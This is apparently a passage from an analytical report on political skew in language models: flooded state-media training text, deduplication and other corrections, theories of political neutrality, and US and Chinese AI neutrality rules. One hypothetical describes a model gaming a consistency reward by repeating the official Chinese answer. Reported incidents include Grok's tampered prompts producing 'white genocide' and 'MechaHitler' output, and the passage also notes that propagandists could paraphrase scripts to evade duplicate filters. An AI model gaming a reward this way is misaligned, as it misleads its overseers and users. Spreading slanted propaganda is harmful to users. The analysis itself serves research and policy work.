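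Translating a question into English can also lose local knowledge. Vietnamese text probably covers Vietnamese land disputes in far more detail than English text does, including facts that embarrass local officials. The translator also has to choose English words for politically loaded terms, and those words can favor one side before the model starts to answer.

A better approach is to have the model draft answers in several languages and compare them. If the drafts agree, the comparison only takes some extra computing. If they disagree, the system can retrieve evidence on the disputed point without assuming that any language is right, then give every user the same facts and explain who disputes them.

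Developers could also train for consistency across languages by adapting the method of Phan and colleagues, who expect it to work for political systems outside the United States. Rewarding agreement alone would be risky, because the model could earn the reward by giving the official Chinese answer in English as well. The reward would have to depend on evidence from outside the model, at least for factual questions.

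### Changing answers and changing what the model has learned

A system prompt or a steering vector works only while it is in place. If a business leaves out the prompt when it builds its own product, the skewed answers can return. Post-training changes the weights, but it may mostly teach a model when to express what it learned from the corpus, without removing it.

The Llama experiment shows that political slant can survive ordinary post-training. After training every version of the model on the Chinese text, Waight and colleagues trained them all on the same English instructions, and the versions trained on scripted news still praised the Chinese government in Chinese. Those instructions weren't meant to correct political slant, so a programme designed for that purpose might do better.

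Training on balanced pairs had some effect beyond the wording of answers to the practised prompts. Phan and colleagues asked Qwen to choose between American policy proposals, a task that wasn't part of the training, and placed it on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, which is still clearly on the Democratic side.

Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily undo the effect of particular training data without damaging the model. This is a strong reason to correct the corpus before pretraining, even though doing so costs more and there is less evidence that it works.

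Researchers can test how thoroughly a correction worked by removing the system prompt, asking questions in languages and formats that the training didn't cover, or having the model continue an unfinished news article. They can also fine-tune the corrected model briefly on unrelated text. If the slant comes back quickly, the correction probably only suppressed it.

Developers most need an experiment that runs in the opposite direction from the Llama study. Researchers would pretrain otherwise identical models from scratch on different versions of a corpus: the flooded original, one with the copies collapsed, and others with labels or added independent reporting. They would then give all the models the same post-training and ask them the same political questions in several languages. Ceron and colleagues also propose future work on how changing the training data affects a model's political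 positions. Small models would be enough for a first attempt, although the results might not carry over to commercial ones.

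## Whether developers can correct the skew without imposing their own politics

A developer who reduces 24 copies of a Chinese government script to one knows this will make the model less favourable to Beijing. A party official could reasonably ask how that differs from propaganda for the other side. The answer depends on what neutrality requires, which political philosophers have debated for decades, mostly with states in mind.

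### Neutral aims, reasons and effects

John Rawls wrote, in a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, that neutrality may mean the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (a person's whole view of life and morality) over another. He thought it impractical to require equal effects as well, since any constitution helps some ways of life to spread and others to die out. Joseph Raz, who criticised the ideal of a neutral state, held that neutrality must also consider effects.

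Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates three versions of the idea:

- Under neutrality of aim, the state must not adopt a policy in order to make one conception of the good life more or less successful.
- Under neutrality of justification, its basic reason for a policy must not be a judgement about the value of a particular conception.
- Under neutrality of effects, a policy must not make one conception more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless the state offsets the difference.

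Patten considers neutrality of aim and neutrality of reason too lenient. A government might give one church special privileges to strengthen the state's authority, without caring whether the church's teachings are true. Its aim and its reason would both be neutral, but few people would call the policy neutral. Neutrality of effects is too strict, because almost every law fails it. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers.

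Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a few want to play cricket, so the softball players have regular games while the cricketers never find enough players. The town has still treated both groups equally, because it gave them the same right to use the field.

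In *Culture, Citizenship, and Community* (2000), Joseph Carens doubted that a state can avoid involvement in culture, since it has to conduct its business in some language. He argued that it should weigh each group's claims to support in their context, and called this evenhandedness. Patten uses the word for one way of achieving equal treatment. For example, a town that builds a skateboard park for some residents would also build swimming pools and squash courts for others.

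A rule that counts each text once, however many copies exist, applies to all sides alike. Paying to translate exiled writers' work helps a particular group, so it would treat the sides evenly only if the developer also looked for good missing text from the others.

Three ways to reduce the weight of scripted news fare differently under the four requirements. The effects column shows how each result compares with the uncorrected corpus.

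| Decision and reason | Aim | Justification | Effects | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete articles that praise Beijing, because Beijing doesn't deserve praise | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Exclude all Chinese sites, because checking them for spam costs too much | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Count every copied text once, because copies add no information | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

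Excluding all Chinese sites to save money can favor some political views over others, even if nobody at the company has an opinion about Chinese politics. The rule removes independent Chinese bloggers along with state newspapers and leaves every other country's copies in place.

A rule that counts duplicate texts once could fail to be neutral only in its effects, and whether it does depends on the baseline. The rule hurts the Chinese government relative to the corpus as crawled. But if the baseline is the corpus that would exist had the government never ordered newspapers to print its scripts, the rule changes little, and keeping the copies helps the government.

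If a developer adopted this rule in order to weaken Beijing, the rule wouldn't be neutral in aim, even though the resulting model would be identical. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent, so outsiders can't check aims and reasons directly. But they can check whether a rule treats everyone's copies alike, so neutrality of treatment is the most useful of the four kinds for judging a correction.

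### The sceptic's argument

The case against correction has three steps:

1. Correcting a skew requires a baseline, because a skew is a departure from something.
2. Every baseline favours someone.
3. Therefore every correction imposes somebody's politics.

Correction methods that aim at a particular result require someone to choose a political baseline. When a developer trains a model to answer midway between two reference answers, for example, whoever writes those answers sets the baseline. A developer can apply a rule that counts distinct texts rather than copies without deciding how favourable the finished corpus should be to either side. The developer still has to choose what to count, but the reason for counting distinct texts holds no matter who made the copies.

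Step 2 uses "favours" loosely, because keeping only one copy of a repeated script helps whichever side has copied less. In the earlier example of 100 documents, applying this rule to the government's script lowered the share that called an institution democratic from 43 to 26 percent. If a foreign campaign group had instead placed the 24 copies, with a script calling the institution undemocratic, the same rule would have raised the share from 19 to 25 percent. A government that loses by the rule could avoid the loss by letting newspapers write their own articles.

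The conclusion is true in a weak sense. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* points out that a neutrality principle based on equality or autonomy can't be neutral about all values. Patten accepts this and calls neutrality a "downstream" value. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral between the two.

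Giving less weight to repeated copies of a text also rests on a value, that people should be able to weigh the evidence for themselves. A government that believes the ruling party should guide public opinion will reject that value. But supporters and opponents of a carbon tax can both accept it, whereas they could not both accept a rule that deleted one side's arguments.

Patten's theory also limits who can complain about unequal treatment. It bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, so anyone who denies that opportunity to others contradicts themselves by demanding it for themselves. A government that imprisons its critics therefore has a weak claim to equal treatment for its scripts. Chinese citizens who sincerely agree with their government have a much stronger claim, and a developer owes them a fair account of their view.

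If neutrality comes in degrees, as Raz thought, a developer could try to measure how much room a correction leaves for the developer's politics. For example, two employees with opposing politics could separately apply the same rule to 1,000 documents. They might disagree about 5 documents if the rule is to remove duplicates and about 300 if it is to remove propaganda. The sceptic treats the two rules alike, even though the second leaves much more to the employees' judgement.

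The argument also applies to leaving the skew uncorrected. Raz discussed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one is unlikely to think him neutral. A developer is more involved than the father, since it collects the text and trains the model on it. If every baseline imposes a politics, so does the uncorrected text, and the sceptic has no reason to prefer it.

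### Do models share their makers' politics?

The sceptic can still argue that developers fail in practice. The best-known evidence is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in January 2026). The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning politics. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. The researchers had tagged the figures by what they stood for, such as human rights or nationalisation, and compared the average ratings for 61 tags.

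Chinese models answering in Chinese were less favourable than American models answering in English to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Language could explain much of this, so comparisons within one language and country are more informative. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. In Chinese, Alibaba's model favoured advocates for disadvantaged groups more than Baidu's did.

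These comparisons suggest that companies' decisions matter, but they are weak evidence that models share their makers' politics. The researchers did not measure the politics of anyone at the companies. They also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's, while Meta's resembled Google's, which would be strange if each model shared its makers' politics. Some of the differences may come from the ratings, since each model judged the tone of its own text. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little.

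Teuken's results matched its makers' intentions most clearly. They designed the German model to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and it was an outlier on the progressive side in French and Spanish. However, with only 7 billion parameters, it was also one of the smallest models in the study.

### Deliberate steering at xAI and in China

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for Grok's account on the social network X. For several hours, the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering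 for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised further checks.

This change clearly fails on aim. Users noticed it within hours because it was clumsy. An instruction to describe South African land reform slightly more harshly, and only when users asked about it, might have stayed in place for months.

Chinese law requires this kind of steering. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power. The rules fail on aim and justification because they are meant to protect one political system. They may explain some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals and its favourable answers about China, but the training corpus could also explain the favourable answers. The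 rules also seem to leave companies some freedom, since Alibaba's and Baidu's models differ.

### The American government's definition of neutrality

The United States has tried to require neutrality, though only of the models that its own agencies buy. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles":

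- Truth-seeking means that models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality means that models don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

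The argument for the order is reasonable. A government serves citizens of every party and, like any customer, can refuse to buy a product that distorts facts. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The order does not regulate the private market, and it lets companies meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

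However, the only ideology the order names is DEI, which most of its supporters oppose. By Patten's test, this is unequal treatment. If a Democratic president reissued the order and changed only "DEI" to "Christian nationalism", many of the original order's supporters would call it censorship.

The neutrality principle also fits one-sided training text poorly because it covers only judgements encoded "intentionally". If a model absorbs Beijing's account of Taiwan from thousands of newspapers, its developer has not encoded that account on purpose, so only the truth-seeking principle could apply. A developer who corrects the model does act on purpose, and a hostile official could accuse it of encoding an ideology. The developer would be safer if it had corrected the corpus by a general rule and disclosed that rule.

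The Office of Management and Budget dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle in its guidance for carrying out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI, but Axios observed in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) that the guidance reads more like the rules for high-risk contracts.

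Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. For more sensitive uses, they can also request system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts. The guidance also says that some benchmarks will need to compare several languages, which could reveal gaps like the one Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English.

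Agencies can also ask what a company changed to comply with the regulations of any government other than the American one, which would expose changes made under China's rules. The guidance doesn't cover changes made to please the American government, though an evenhanded version would. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause with a broader definition. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Most of this definition doesn't depend on intention, so a skew that came from the training text would count. The department can demand corrections at the company's expense, withhold payment or end the contract.

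Taken literally, though, the clause forbids some accurate answers. Telling a user that vaccines don't cause autism disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. The clause also requires accuracy but has no rule for which requirement takes priority.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, went through three versions of its own AI clause in 2026. The March draft named DEI as a dogma. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* objected that it offered no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, so a company's ordinary tests for demographic bias might count as forbidden ideology. The June draft was stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, because it required contractors to ensure compliance rather than just make commercial efforts. Palantir,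 Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final version mostly drops the neutrality principle. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements, and that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model's use at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the effective date was 19 October 2026, with a formal rulemaking to follow.

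The change pleased several critics. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thinks the change reflects how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worries that officials could use it against views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees less opportunity for political misuse than before, though some remains.

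McSherry's worry could arise when a federal employee asks how China's government works and the model calls it an autocracy. One official might see that as an accurate description and another as an unrequested opinion. But the executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow both principles, so they can't avoid such judgements altogether.

### Rules about production and the problem of public broadcasters

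A developer can reduce the influence of its own politics by writing rules about how a text was produced instead of about its content. But rules aimed at state media also exclude public broadcasters. Excluding every outlet with government funding would remove the BBC and Deutsche Welle along with Xinhua. A rule based on who appoints an outlet's leadership has the same problem, because British ministers choose the BBC's chair.

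The important difference between the BBC and Xinhua is that BBC editors can publish stories that embarrass their government without losing their jobs. A developer would have to judge each outlet's editorial independence separately, and people would dispute some of those judgments.

Counting duplicate texts only once avoids these verdicts because the rule applies to texts, not outlets. It does not affect the BBC's own reports, but it also misses a state newspaper that writes a new article every day under instructions. A developer who relied on this rule alone would correct less of the skew, but the correction would be easier to defend.

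Rules about how a text was produced can also be pretexts for political filtering. For example, a rule that leaves out anonymous pages looks like ordinary quality control but would remove much of what dissidents in a dictatorship write, because they have good reasons not to sign their work.

### Reversing the flood

One way to detect a pretext is to ask whether the developer would apply the same rule if the repeated text favoured the other side. An American developer who discounts scripted Chinese newspapers should be equally willing to discount identical press releases from environmental groups and the message that Sinclair Broadcast Group, an owner of local television stations, had dozens of its news anchors read in 2018.

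Real cases are never exactly symmetrical, so the developer can find excuses for treating them differently. It could point out that Sinclair is a private company, or that viewers could switch to another station. Both differences are real and may justify a different judgement about Sinclair, but they don't make the copies of its script any more informative. People are also poor judges of what they would accept in a situation they don't expect to face.

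Engineers could test a filter for political bias by running it on two versions of a small corpus, which would be more reliable than imagining the results. One version would contain 24 copies of a script that praises a policy, and the other would contain 24 copies of a script that attacks it, matched for length and style. If the filter removed 22 copies of the praise and only 9 of the attack, it would be responding to the content, whatever its designers intended. The test can't establish that a filter is sensible, since one that deleted everything would pass.

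### Published rules and outside audits

After the incident in May 2025, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links the failure to changes in its instructions, one of which xAI then removed. Publishing the prompts made them easier for outsiders to examine, but it didn't prevent the failure. Published rules can also be unfair, as China's rules for chatbots show.

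The strongest objection to publishing rules about the corpus is that propagandists can read them. If a developer announces that it treats two pages as duplicates at a similarity of 0.8, a ministry can have a language model rewrite its script until no two versions are that similar. The developer could publish the rule and the results of a reversed-flood test but keep the exact threshold private. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer about the threshold, unless an independent auditor could check it.

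An audit can test whether a company followed its own rules or whether its model's answers are balanced. Checking whether a company followed its rules requires access to logs but no political judgment, and such an audit could have established how somebody changed Grok's prompt without approval. An audit of the answers needs a standard of balance, so the auditor's politics can influence the result.

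Baker Botts criticised GSA's March draft for letting the government test models for ideological content with undisclosed benchmarks. Secrecy prevents companies from training on the questions, but also from challenging unfair ones. An auditor could keep the questions secret while using them and publish them after replacing them.

### Public input and user choice

A developer can also let the public help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. A vote works less well for deciding how to treat Chinese newspapers. Americans would be judging other people's news, while many of the people most affected live in China and can't speak freely. A majority could also vote to discount a minority's publications.

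People can better judge a general rule if they don't know whom it will help. A survey could describe a dataset containing many copies of the same articles and ask whether a developer should count each text once. Half of the participants would read that the articles support their own side, and the other half that they support their opponents. If both halves approve of the rule by similar margins, the developer has some evidence that people accept it for reasons other than political advantage. If approval is much lower among participants whose side the rule hurts, critics will probably call the rule partisan.

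Buyl and colleagues draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that democracy needs open competition between viewpoints more than claims of neutrality. They warn that governments could abuse any legal requirement of neutrality, and would prefer that governments require transparency and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They also suggest letting users adjust a model's political position.

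Research that Fisher and colleagues cite has found that people prefer models that reinforce their views, so given a choice, many would pick a model that shares their bias. Choice also does little for people whose government blocks other models. Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments might encourage home-grown models that reflect local views, particularly where people speak languages with little text online. But a model that reflected the local text in Turkmen would mostly reflect the government's view.

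Users can choose more sensibly if they can see what a correction changes. When a chatbot answers from web search, it could offer two versions, one that gives every copy of an article full weight and one that counts each text once. A party official who suspects propaganda could then compare the two answers and see what counting each text once had changed. This would need only a second ranking of the search results, whereas doing the same for what a model learned in pretraining would require a second model.
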